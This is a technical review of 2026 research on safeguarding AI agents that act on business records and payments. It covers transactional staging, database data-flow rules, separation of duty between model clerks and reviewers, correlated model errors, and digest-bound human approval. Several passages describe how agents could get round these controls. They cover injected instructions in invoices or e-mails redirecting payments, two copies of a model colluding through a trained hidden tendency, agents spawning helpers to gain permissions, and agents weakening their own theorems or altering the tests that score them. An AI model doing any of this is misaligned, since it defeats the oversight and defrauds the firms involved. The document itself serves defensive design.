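*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version-control layer beneath Bauplan. Each commit lists the current version of every table, and a branch is a pointer to a commit. Merging updates the catalogue without moving any data. Organisations create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, 95% of them in about 80 milliseconds or less. Old commits remain available, so a firm can restore a table that an agent has ruined, but it can't undo decisions people made using the bad data.

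Using Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples, Sheng and colleagues also found a flaw in the design. When a run fails, its branch stays open so that engineers can inspect it. A second agent can start a branch from the failed one and later merge its own branch into production, along with the half-finished tables. Banning such branches would fix this, but it would also stop an agent from repairing a late step without recomputing the early ones. Sheng and colleagues left open whether to ban them. A validator that tests whether the tables about to go live belong together would catch the problem wherever the branch came from.

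### Cordon's semantic transactions

Many agents also edit files, run commands and send messages. In the main example in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but the message may expose the key.

Cordon puts the whole task into one "semantic transaction" with three phases. While the agent prepares its work, file changes go to a shadow copy and messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each step used. It then validates all of this together. Finally, it either commits or aborts, and the condition for committing is

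commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T is the transaction, and Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. E is the external effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cordon therefore commits only if the transaction is valid under the current Cₜ, every external effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every local change. If it aborts, it discards the shadow copy and blocks the messages.

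A transaction is valid if it satisfies nine invariants. For example, nothing derived from a secret may reach an unauthorised recipient, and untrusted input can't by itself justify a change to a sensitive file. Each human approval covers only one action, one recipient and one period. Cordon records a violation if an operation with side effects happens outside the transaction.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches, such as tool permissions and output filters, stopped 14, noticed five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one of them, a setup note led the agent to run a helper command that looked routine but added a line to a file that controls remote logins. The shadow copy showed which file had changed. Chen and colleagues built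 the workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk that Cordon's invariants address. The result therefore shows that the invariants work against the risks they were written for, but it doesn't show how many unforeseen attacks they would stop.

The time Cordon added depended mostly on approvals. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the approver accepted everything. When the approver rejected risky transactions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, because rejection ended some runs early. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, but a firm shouldn't expect that saving on harmless work, which has no unsafe runs to cut short. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, agents completed 90% and 100% of ordinary tasks with Cordon, and 87.5% and 100% without it.

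Rolling back took about four milliseconds, and the interrupted task could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the standard version-control program, typically left 73 differences, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. But Cordon can undo only changes that pass through it. If a plugin changes a remote service in a way Cordon can't observe, Cordon can at best block the plugin or record that it ran.

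### Rules about where a value came from

Cordon has to record a message's history because the text alone may not reveal that it came from a secret. Expense records have the same problem. An ordinary database constraint can require a deduction to be between 0% and 100%, or require the receipt number on an expense to exist in the table of receipts, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the expense came from that receipt. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* makes a similar point about tool calls, which can be correctly formatted even if an attacker chose the values.

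*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026), a paper from Columbia University, presents a system that lets a firm write rules about how data may move between tables. In its example, an agent prepares a tax return by reading a table called Receipts and filling an empty table called Expenses with the deductible share of each cost. American law limits the deduction for meals to 50%. A check on Expenses alone can't enforce this limit, because the category "meal" is in Receipts. Hiding the meal receipts from the agent wouldn't work either, because it needs them to prepare the return.

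The rule for meals applies to every query that reads Receipts and writes to Expenses. Its condition is

`Receipts.cat != 'Meal' OR Expenses.biz_use <= 50%`

where `cat` is the receipt's category and `biz_use` is the share deducted. If a row breaks this rule, the system removes the row. A second rule requires every expense to derive from a receipt with the same number:

`Receipts.id = Expenses.id`

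If a query breaks this one, the system cancels the whole query.

Suppose receipt 1 is for $30 of paper, receipt 2 is for a $60 train ticket and receipt 3 is for an $80 dinner. The agent submits a query that copies all three and deducts each in full:

```
INSERT INTO Expenses
SELECT id, item, cost, 100% FROM Receipts
```

All three rows derive from receipts with matching numbers, so the query satisfies the second rule. The paper and the ticket aren't meals, so the system inserts them. The dinner is a meal deducted at 100%, so the system drops that row and warns the agent, which can submit the dinner again at 50% and deduct $40. If the agent instead typed in a car that appears on no receipt, the system would cancel the query. It would also cancel the query if the agent typed in the dinner with every detail correct, because the values would have come from the agent and not from the receipt.

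These two rules still allow many invalid changes. Neither compares amounts, so a query could copy the dinner's number, multiply its cost by ten and deduct 50% of $800. A further condition could require the costs to match. Both rules also depend on the Receipts table being correct. If the agent can edit that table, it can relabel the dinner as travel, so the firm has to protect the receipts as carefully as the expenses.

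The rules also cover only one query at a time. An agent could copy the receipts into a scratch table, then use that table to fill Expenses. The meal rule wouldn't apply to the second query, because that query doesn't read Receipts. The rule on matching receipts would block it in this example, but a firm with only the meal rule would have no protection against this workaround. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, warns that a sequence of queries can violate a policy even if no single query does. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia that works on the system, lists rules that span several agent turns as future work.

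Tracing every output row back to its inputs can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu instead rewrite each query so that the database evaluates the rule while it computes the answer. Across five database engines, the average overhead on a standard set of queries was close to zero. On one engine, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query but one, which needed a slower way of combining tables. In DAPLab's example, a query that takes 100 milliseconds takes 100.11 milliseconds with the rule.

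DAPLab also asked two frontier models whether queries had broken the meal rule. Each model received the policy, the query and its result. The models judged ten queries at each setting of reasoning effort, five of which complied, and neither model scored above 50% at any setting. GPT 5.5 scored 50% by rejecting every query.

A test this small is weak evidence of how well models judge compliance in general. Five correct answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval for true accuracy of about 19% to 81%, and all the queries concerned one rule and synthetic receipts. But in a larger test by Summers and Wu, GPT-5.2 judged 1,000 updates to the status of records, 30% of them forbidden, and made no mistakes, though the rule was simpler. A better reason to put a rule in the database is that it treats every row the same way, however the agent phrased the query. In the larger test, it was also about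 a hundred times faster than the model.

### Payments and messages

A database can discard an expense row, but a firm can't unsend an e-mail and can recover a payment only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether software can undo or delay them. A refundable hotel booking can go ahead at once, since the system can cancel it later. A local file change can wait until commit. An e-mail or a bank transfer has to wait until then, because the system can't undo it afterwards.

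To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran tasks that failed or became invalid around the time of sending a message. Each method had 500 chances to send a message that should not have been sent.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restart from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, holding messages until commit | 0 |
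| Atomix, with the message wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid messages in a parallel test. The last row shows how much depends on the person who classifies the tools. That classification is part of the trusted computing base, and the agent must not be able to influence it.

Waiting also limits what the agent can do. While a message is queued, the agent has a notice of this but no reply from the supplier. If the next step depends on the reply, the firm has to commit the message and then begin a new transaction. A negotiation therefore becomes a series of small commitments that a later rollback cannot cancel.

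Even a perfect queue can't guarantee that two payments both go out or neither does. If the bank accepts $2,000 for the chair supplier and then refuses $500 for the printer, Atomix can only record which payment went out and which failed. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) suggests that outside services let callers reserve an action before they confirm or cancel it. The bank would set aside both sums, and the firm would confirm only if both reservations succeeded. This works for payments because the bank can hold the money, but reserving an e-mail would only mean not sending it yet.

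A crash can leave the firm unsure whether a payment went out. Cordon gives each external action a unique key, which lets services that support such keys recognise a repeated request. After a crash, Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a record for someone to investigate.

### Two changes that are valid only apart

Suppose the firm has $10,000 in cash and a rule that open orders may not exceed that sum. Two agents work on separate copies of the records that start with no open orders. One orders desks for $6,000 and the other orders printers for $5,000. Each copy is valid on its own, and the changes merge without a conflict because the agents added different rows. The merged records contain $11,000 in open orders, which breaks the rule.

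Database researchers call this write skew. *Verifying Isolation Levels of Database Implementations for Free Using Separation Logic* (2026) notes that it can occur under snapshot isolation, in which each transaction works from a fixed snapshot of the data. Serializability prevents it by requiring the same result as running the transactions in sequence. In a programming example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while another finds the definition and adds a reference to it. Because the agents edit different files, the merge succeeds, but the program breaks. GitLake's low rate of merge conflicts, about ten in 100,000 attempts, therefore doesn't indicate how often incompatible changes merge without a conflict.

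The validator can catch the excess orders if it tests the merged records just before publication and no other change is allowed between the test and publication. Once the desks are in the published records, the validator adds the printers, gets a total of $11,000 and rejects the second transaction.

Retesting can't catch a problem that the written conditions don't cover. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair services running a faulty version of some software, and another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second read the faulty version before the first repaired it. Both reported success, but the trial copy still had the fault. The result would have been correct if either agent had finished before the other started. A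 validator would have accepted the final state unless somebody had written a condition that the trial copy must match the repaired service.

The stricter remedy is to check that what the agent read is still true. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, extend this check to facts outside the database. For example, an agent may choose a supplier with a valid safety certificate, which the issuer then revokes before the order goes through. Their system keeps the relevant inputs from changing until the commit is complete. In strict mode, it rejects the order if any input has changed. In a looser mode, it may approve the order again under the current facts. The prototype blocked every anomaly that He and Yu introduced and added about three milliseconds per commit.

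Rejecting an agent's changes wastes more work when the agent has run for a long time. On Lyu and colleagues' ten contested workloads, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials. Making agents wait for locked data removed almost all the time saved by running them together, and making them start again after a conflict was slower than running them one at a time. CoAgent instead notifies an agent of what has changed and lets it repair the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, with nearly the same correctness. It relies on the model to recognise which changes matter, and a cheaper model misjudged this in 5% of trials. A hostile agent could ignore the notice, so a firm could use CoAgent to save work but would still need the validator to retest the result.

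### A real receipt for a purchase that was never made

Suppose a shop owner issues a friend a receipt for a $900 laptop that nobody bought. The receipt is genuine, and the firm's certified procedure enters it in Receipts. An honest agent then copies it into Expenses. The numbers match and the laptop isn't a meal, so Data Flow Control accepts the row. A verifier on a branch would find a receipt for every expense, and Cordon would find that the claim came from an approved source.

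Data Flow Control traces the expense back to a row in Receipts, but nothing in the database proves that the laptop exists. The firm can add a condition that every receipt match a payment on the bank's statement, which neither the shop nor the agent can write to. That stops this claim, because no money changed hands, but not one in which the employee pays with the firm's card and the shop secretly gives the employee the money back in cash. To catch that, someone with no share in the money has to check in person that the firm has the laptop.

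## Separation of duty when the second party may be another model

Having a second person inspect the laptop before the firm pays is separation of duty, which rule C3 requires. The second person may notice the first one's errors, and a thief now needs an accomplice. A firm that already uses a model as its accounts clerk can cheaply add another to review the entries, but it is less clear that the two models count as two parties.

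Separation of duty rests on three premises:

- The parties fail independently, so the reviewer catches most of the clerk's mistakes.
- The parties don't collude.
- Neither party can take the other's role. A buyer who can log in as the cashier doesn't need an accomplice.

### The arithmetic of a second party

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of fault with probability p. Record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's record then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If the two records have correlation r, their covariance is r p(1 − p), and the chance that both miss is the product of the means plus the covariance:

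P(both miss) = p² + r p(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have correlation r, both miss 1% of faults at r = 0 and 5.5% at r = 0.5. At r = 1 both miss the same 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. If p is each reviewer's miss rate, the second reviewer misses a fault the first has missed with probability p + r(1 − p), which is 10% at r = 0 and 55% at r = 0.5.

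Correlation between reviewers' misses matters most when the reviewers are good. At r = 0.5, two reviewers who each miss half of all faults let through 1.5 times as many as independent reviewers would. Two who each miss one fault in a hundred let through about 50 times as many.

Clark and Wilson suggested guarding against fraud by choosing at random who carries out each step, so that conspirators can't count on working together. Suppose two of a firm's ten clerks are conspirators, and the firm draws two clerks for two posts. Only one of the 45 possible pairs consists of both conspirators. The firm should draw the second clerk after the first has acted. Otherwise the conspirators can work honestly until the firm draws them both, which takes nine weeks on average at one draw per working day.

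The calculation changes if the clerks are models. If five of the ten posts run on a model with a hidden tendency to commit a particular fraud, both clerks have that tendency in 10 of the 45 possible pairs. If all ten posts run on it, both clerks have it in every pair, and choosing a pair by lot gives no protection against that fraud.

### How often models make the same mistakes

For errors, the firm needs to know r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine models from seven families, where a family is a group of related models from one developer. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, compared with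 fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, which is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the panel. For k models it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) r),

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so with this correlation no panel could exceed 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same kind of task and still got only about two effective votes.

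Figures for other tasks are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of model judges to check product data for online shops and reports 2.6 effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, depending on the dataset. The table applies the formula for two reviewers to some of the measured error correlations.

| Reviewers | Source | Correlation r | Faults both miss if each misses 10% |
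|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | calculation | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families, product data | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Different families, sentence pairs | Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, sentence pairs | Kohli | 0.44 | 5.0% |
| Same family, product data | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |

The percentages are only a guide, because the models in Kohli's test were wrong about a third of the time and their errors may be correlated differently on easier work. But models make the same mistakes more often than independent reviewers would, and using a reviewer from another model family removes only a small part of that excess.

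Kohli also checked the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, because some of the models' "errors" on disputed sentences may be defensible readings. The panel's effective votes rose only to 2.7 on those items. On a test with fixed answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44. People aren't fully independent either, since ten human labels per item were worth four to six effective votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models provided.

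A firm might instead have two models do the same job and accept the result only if they agree. This check relies on the models seldom making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

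More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Both studies used models that are now old, so the trend may have changed. If it continues, each model will miss fewer faults but r will rise, and r matters most for good reviewers.

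### Models as reviewers

A reviewer has an easier task than the clerk in one respect, because it has a proposed answer to examine. But as Kim and colleagues explain, a model that judges an answer by its own knowledge will pass a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself.

Goel and colleagues had models mark written answers without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

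A lenient judge accepts many wrong answers whoever wrote them, so such results don't quite prove that a model is worst at catching its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this with questions about medical images. It considers only wrong answers, hides which model wrote them, and adjusts for each judge's general leniency. Every model tested was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

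*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much review improves accuracy when a firm discards rejected answers and tries again. This "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass review are right, the gain is 15 points. Across 37 models and nine sets of tasks, the gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed answers from other model families. Stronger models were more likely to pass a wrong answer if it came from themselves or another model in their family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model finds little new. The Qwen3 family showed signs of such checking in 96% of its outputs.

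The reviewer must also be capable enough to find the clerk's errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of three reviewers and couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when reviewing its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so a model's own mistakes aren't always the hardest for it to find. A firm that pairs a strong clerk with a cheap reviewer from another developer may get less from the review than it expects.

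Review is hardest when there is no known correct answer, as with the recommendation to write off half a customer's debt. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50% to 69%, so it may have done little better than chance. Choosing research proposals is very different from checking invoices, but the result is a reason not to use a model as the second party for judgement calls merely because it does well on tests with known answers.

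### Collusion without a meeting

Human conspirators have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other not to report it, but two copies of a model can act together without doing any of this. Suppose training has left a model with a hidden tendency to favour one bank account. The copy that works as clerk proposes a payment to the account, and the copy that works as reviewer approves it, without any message between them that the firm could intercept.

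The measured correlations are of little use in judging this danger because they come from honest mistakes on ordinary questions. Two copies could have r = 0.5 on those questions and r = 1 on the few invoices that trigger the tendency, which are the only ones an adversary needs. Sampling past work wouldn't expose the problem either unless the sample happened to include one of those invoices.

An outsider can cause the same result through text that both models read. If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the clerk propose a false payment, it may also make the reviewer approve it. Using a reviewer from another model family helps if the wording works on only one of the models, but the attacker can include a second wording for the other. The firm could show the reviewer only the proposed entry and the firm's own records. The instruction then can't reach the reviewer unless the clerk copies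 it into the entry, but without the invoice, the reviewer can't tell whether the clerk read it correctly.

Clark and Wilson preferred parties with different motives. A firm can tell one model to process invoices quickly and another to look for reasons to reject them. This gives the models different tasks, but it doesn't remove a tendency they both acquired in training. It doesn't help much with unintentional errors either. Rewording the instructions barely changed the number of effective votes in Kohli's panel, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9.

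### Who counts as a different party

Software can do more to enforce the premise that neither party can take the other's role. A firm can register the clerk and the reviewer as separate users, give them different permissions under rule E2, and keep their passwords in the harness. It also has to stop agents from getting around this separation by starting other agents. If the clerk can create an agent with the reviewer's permissions, it can use that agent to approve its own proposals, and the log will still show two names.

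The rules are written in terms of users, and with human staff it is usually obvious that two users are two people. With models, a certifier who applies rule C3 to a list of account names would approve a system in which one model holds every post. What needs to be separate depends on the danger. Separate accounts are enough to stop the clerk from running the payment procedure. To catch the clerk's honest mistakes, the firm needs a reviewer that makes different ones, which separate accounts don't provide. To guard against a tendency from training, it needs a different model, preferably from a different developer, although developers may have trained on some of the same text.

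### Ways to restore some independence

The best-known remedy is to use a reviewer from another model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 items (software, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the items and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. In the main comparison, a new session of Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64, or 42.7%.

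Both models missed the same 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31, a little below the figures in the table. But most of the shared misses occurred because each model was poor at finding errors, missing more than half on its own. With models this weak at review, improving either one would help more than making their misses independent.

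The experiment doesn't establish that the gain came from using a different model. In cases where all the sessions worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a statistically significant difference. The main comparison also used one of the better pairings. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Because Claude planted the errors deliberately, the test doesn't show how well it finds its unintentional mistakes.

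A model's developer is at best a rough guide to whether it will make the same mistakes as another model. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a correlation of 0.60. Li and colleagues instead chose panels by measured overlap. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became 25% to 56% more diverse by the study's measure, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A firm could similarly test several candidate reviewers on last year's ledger, where it already knows the errors, and pick the one that catches those the clerk misses.

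Giving the reviewer different information probably helps more than using a different model. If a forged invoice is perfectly legible, two unrelated models will agree on the same false figure. A reviewer that receives the storeroom's arrival record can find the mismatch even if it is the same model as the clerk, because the record comes from someone who has seen the chairs. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* allows an agent to act on a value from an untrusted source only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the firm's own register and the bank, or if the user authorises that exact action.

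The paper lists three ways an attacker can make one source look like several: the agent summarises the attacker's text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants it in several places. The proposed system counts none of these as confirmation. In a small formal model of the system, a program examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which untrusted data led to an action without the required support. The firm still has to judge whether two sources are independent. If somebody filled in the supplier register from a forged e-mail, the register does not independently confirm that e-mail.

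The second party can also be a program with fixed rules. A gate that compares the amount with the order doesn't share the model's training, and the wording of an invoice can't change how it decides. In the tax-rule test, neither of the two models judged more than half the queries correctly, but a database can apply that rule to every row. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides an agent's work among a planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor, and the gate applies fixed rules regardless of which model proposed the action. Programs can still share faults, as the two Lean checkers did when they accepted the same false proof. A fixed rule also covers only what somebody could write down, so the firm still needs another party to catch errors like the hotel bill recorded under office supplies.

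### Models that write the gates

A program that checks a clerk's entries is independent of the clerk only if its faults are independent of the clerk's faults. This is harder to arrange when models write the programs. A firm that has models write most of its code will probably also have them write its gates, its tests and the software that stores its permission lists, and the same model may propose the entries those gates are meant to check.

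Under rule E4, whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. But the author, the certifier and the clerk could be three sessions of the same model under three account names. The firm would formally satisfy E4, but a fault the author deliberately put in might pass certification, and the clerk could then use it.

Copies of a model can also make the same honest mistake. Suppose the firm requires a second signature on orders above $2,500, including sales tax. The model that writes the gate overlooks the tax. A copy of it makes the same mistake and prepares a $2,450 order without asking for a second signature. At 10% tax the order costs $2,695, but the gate accepts it. A third copy that tests the gate may also overlook the tax and choose test cases without it, so the tests would pass too.

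E4 separates certifying from running. It allows a model to write the code, but it matters who or what establishes that the code is right. In Philipp's project, a proof assistant tested the agents' proofs and a person reviewed the specifications, so neither check came from another copy of the model that wrote the code. If another session of the model had read the code and approved it, the firm would have had only correlated review. Where no proof is available, a reviewer from another model family and test cases from real past errors are weaker substitutes, and a person can read the most important parts.

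### L3M's division of powers

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that applies separation of duty to agents that write code, including tools for their own use. No party that can author an effect may also authorise it. The harness is written in Lean, so its developers could prove theorems about some of the checks it runs. They assume that an attacker may completely control the model's output, and rely on the harness to limit what the model can then do.

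The basic pattern has a writer, a gate and an executor. For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. If the agent changes any of these afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the harness won't run the Makefile, so the agent can't get a harmless version approved and then substitute another. The agent also can't supply arguments when the Makefile runs.

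Two agents can divide the work in a similar way. A builder writes and compiles a program but has no permission to run the result. A runner receives the finished program, can't change it, and can write only to a new, empty folder. If an attacker takes over the builder, any harmful program it writes does nothing until another party hands it to the runner. Compiling can also execute code, so the builder works in a sandbox too. This arrangement is optional, and L3M users have to set it up.

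L3M also addresses the risk that an agent will start other agents to help it get around its limits. An agent can't grant itself permissions, and when it starts another agent, the harness refuses any request for permissions the first agent lacks. Eisenach and colleagues proved these properties for the relevant checks. They argue, but don't prove, that the checks combine safely, and they don't claim a theorem about a whole session.

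L3M allows an agent to write a tool and then run it, but this doesn't breach E4. The tool has to declare which kinds of access it needs, the harness checks the declaration, and the tool can't reach anything the agent couldn't already reach. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the agent has combined procedures it already had permission to run in a new way, so the lists don't need to change. A tool that wrote directly to the ledger would be different, because somebody would have to certify that it left the records valid.

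When L3M can't undo an action and hasn't limited its reach in advance, it has a second model review the action. The reviewer has no tools. It reads the proposed action and the agent's stated reason, then labels the action safe or unsafe. An unreadable verdict counts as unsafe. The agent can then withdraw the action, defend it for one more round or choose another method. If the two models still disagree, a person decides. If nobody is available, the harness rejects the action. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if the firm hasn't set one up. Given the evidence on self-review, that fallback offers little independence. Eisenach and colleagues don't rely on it, and describe review as "defence in depth, not a boundary".

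They tested it on 37 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. Review added roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt, and didn't significantly change how many tasks the agent completed. The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" for about two thirds of the actions. When it wasn't, about nine in ten of the second rounds ended with "safe". The agent may have corrected false alarms or talked the reviewer out of justified objections, and the figures don't show which. Because the tasks were ordinary work, the experiment doesn't show how many harmful actions the reviewer would stop.

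An agent that works on L3M itself may also be able to write its own gates. If the agent's change breaks one of the proved theorems, the new version won't build. But the agent could weaken the theorem until its change passes, or alter the test that scores its work. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that somebody other than the agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under separate permissions. Under this rule, a model at the firm with the chairs may write "record invoice", but it may not decide what counts as a valid invoice or edit the list of who can run the procedure. A person sets the first permissions in L3M, and the harness doesn't prevent that person from giving one agent both halves of a duty.

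## Human approval of what a model proposes

When two models disagree about an action in L3M, a person decides. Many other agents ask a person before every payment, deletion or outgoing message. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 production agent systems surveyed by Wang and colleagues rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. Approval can provide real separation of duty because a person doesn't share the model's training. To provide it, the approver has to see the action that will actually happen, understand what it will do, be able to refuse it, and approve only that action.

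Suppose the agent asks the firm's cashier to approve the payment for the chairs. If the agent writes the request itself, the cashier may read "pay the chair supplier $2,000" while the payment instruction contains someone else's account number. If the request is a line of code, the cashier sees the real action but may not understand it. If a refusal would hold up the whole day's payments, the cashier may feel unable to refuse. If the approval covers the agent's session instead of one payment, the agent can use it for a different payment.

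*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" shows the exact command, but the script it runs can do almost anything.

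### What you see is what you sign

The security rule "what you see is what you sign" requires signers to see exactly what their signature covers. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the rule fails when whoever controls the display gains from showing something other than what is being signed. An agent usually controls the display, because the approval request appears in its own chat window or terminal. To fix this, software outside the agent's reach should display the action and bind the approval to it.

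The binding uses a digest, another name for the kind of hash that L3M computes from an approved Makefile. Write a for a complete description of the action in a fixed format, n for a number that the system uses only once, and H for the hash function. The person approves

h = H(a, n).

The system later carries out an action a′ only if H(a′, n) = h, the approval hasn't expired, and no earlier action has used n. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second description with the same digest, so changing a single digit of the account number makes the comparison fail.

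Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment system of this kind from the company ChainIT. Applied to the chairs, the steps would be:

1. The agent proposes to pay supplier 118 for order 5021.
2. The gate compares the proposal with the order, the arrival record and the invoice. It then writes out the full payment: payer, payee, account number, amount, currency, invoice, one-time number and expiry time.
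3. Trusted software computes the digest and displays the payment to the cashier from the same description. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. The cashier approves on a phone that the agent can't reach, and the phone signs the digest.
5. The payment program computes the digest again from the instruction it is about to send to the bank. If the two match, it marks the one-time number as used and sends the payment.

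Suppose that, after the cashier approves, a hidden instruction in an e-mail leads the agent to replace the supplier's account number. The digest in step 5 no longer matches, so the program refuses to pay. The agent can request approval again, but the cashier will then see the new account number. If the agent instead resubmits the original payment after it has been made, the digest matches, but the one-time number has already been used, so the program doesn't pay the supplier $2,000 twice.

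This works only if the description includes everything that determines the effect. If it contained only "supplier 118" and the payment program looked up the account just before paying, somebody could edit the supplier register after the approval and the digest would still match. Kodathala and colleagues mention a similar problem with files, where the approved path was a link that led to a different location from the one shown in the dialog.

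The display also remains a weak point. The passkey on a phone signs the digest but doesn't show what it stands for, so the cashier relies on the page that displays the payment. The software behind that page is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Even if the page is accurate, the cashier may approve a payment to a forger whose account is already in the supplier register.

### Amount and payee in European law

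European law already requires a limited version of this for electronic payments, known as dynamic linking. Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. A thief who tricks the payer into revealing a linked code can't use it for a different amount or payee, whereas an ordinary one-time code would work for any payment because it shows only that someone has the payer's device. The recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) don't prescribe a technology, but they mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities.

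For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, as the European Banking Authority explains in answer to a question about files with thousands of account numbers. Such a code is weaker than a digest of the whole file because it can miss changes to individual amounts. If the firm approves $2,000 for the chair supplier and $500 for the printer, and someone swaps the amounts, the total and the payees stay the same. A code tied only to those would still be valid, but a digest would change. However, a digest can cover a file with thousands of payments, which is too many for a cashier to read carefully.

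### Citibank's three approvals

On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It mistakenly repaid the principal as well, using its own money, and sent them nearly $900 million in total. Judge Jesse Furman's findings of fact, in his February 2021 judgment, describe how three people missed the error.

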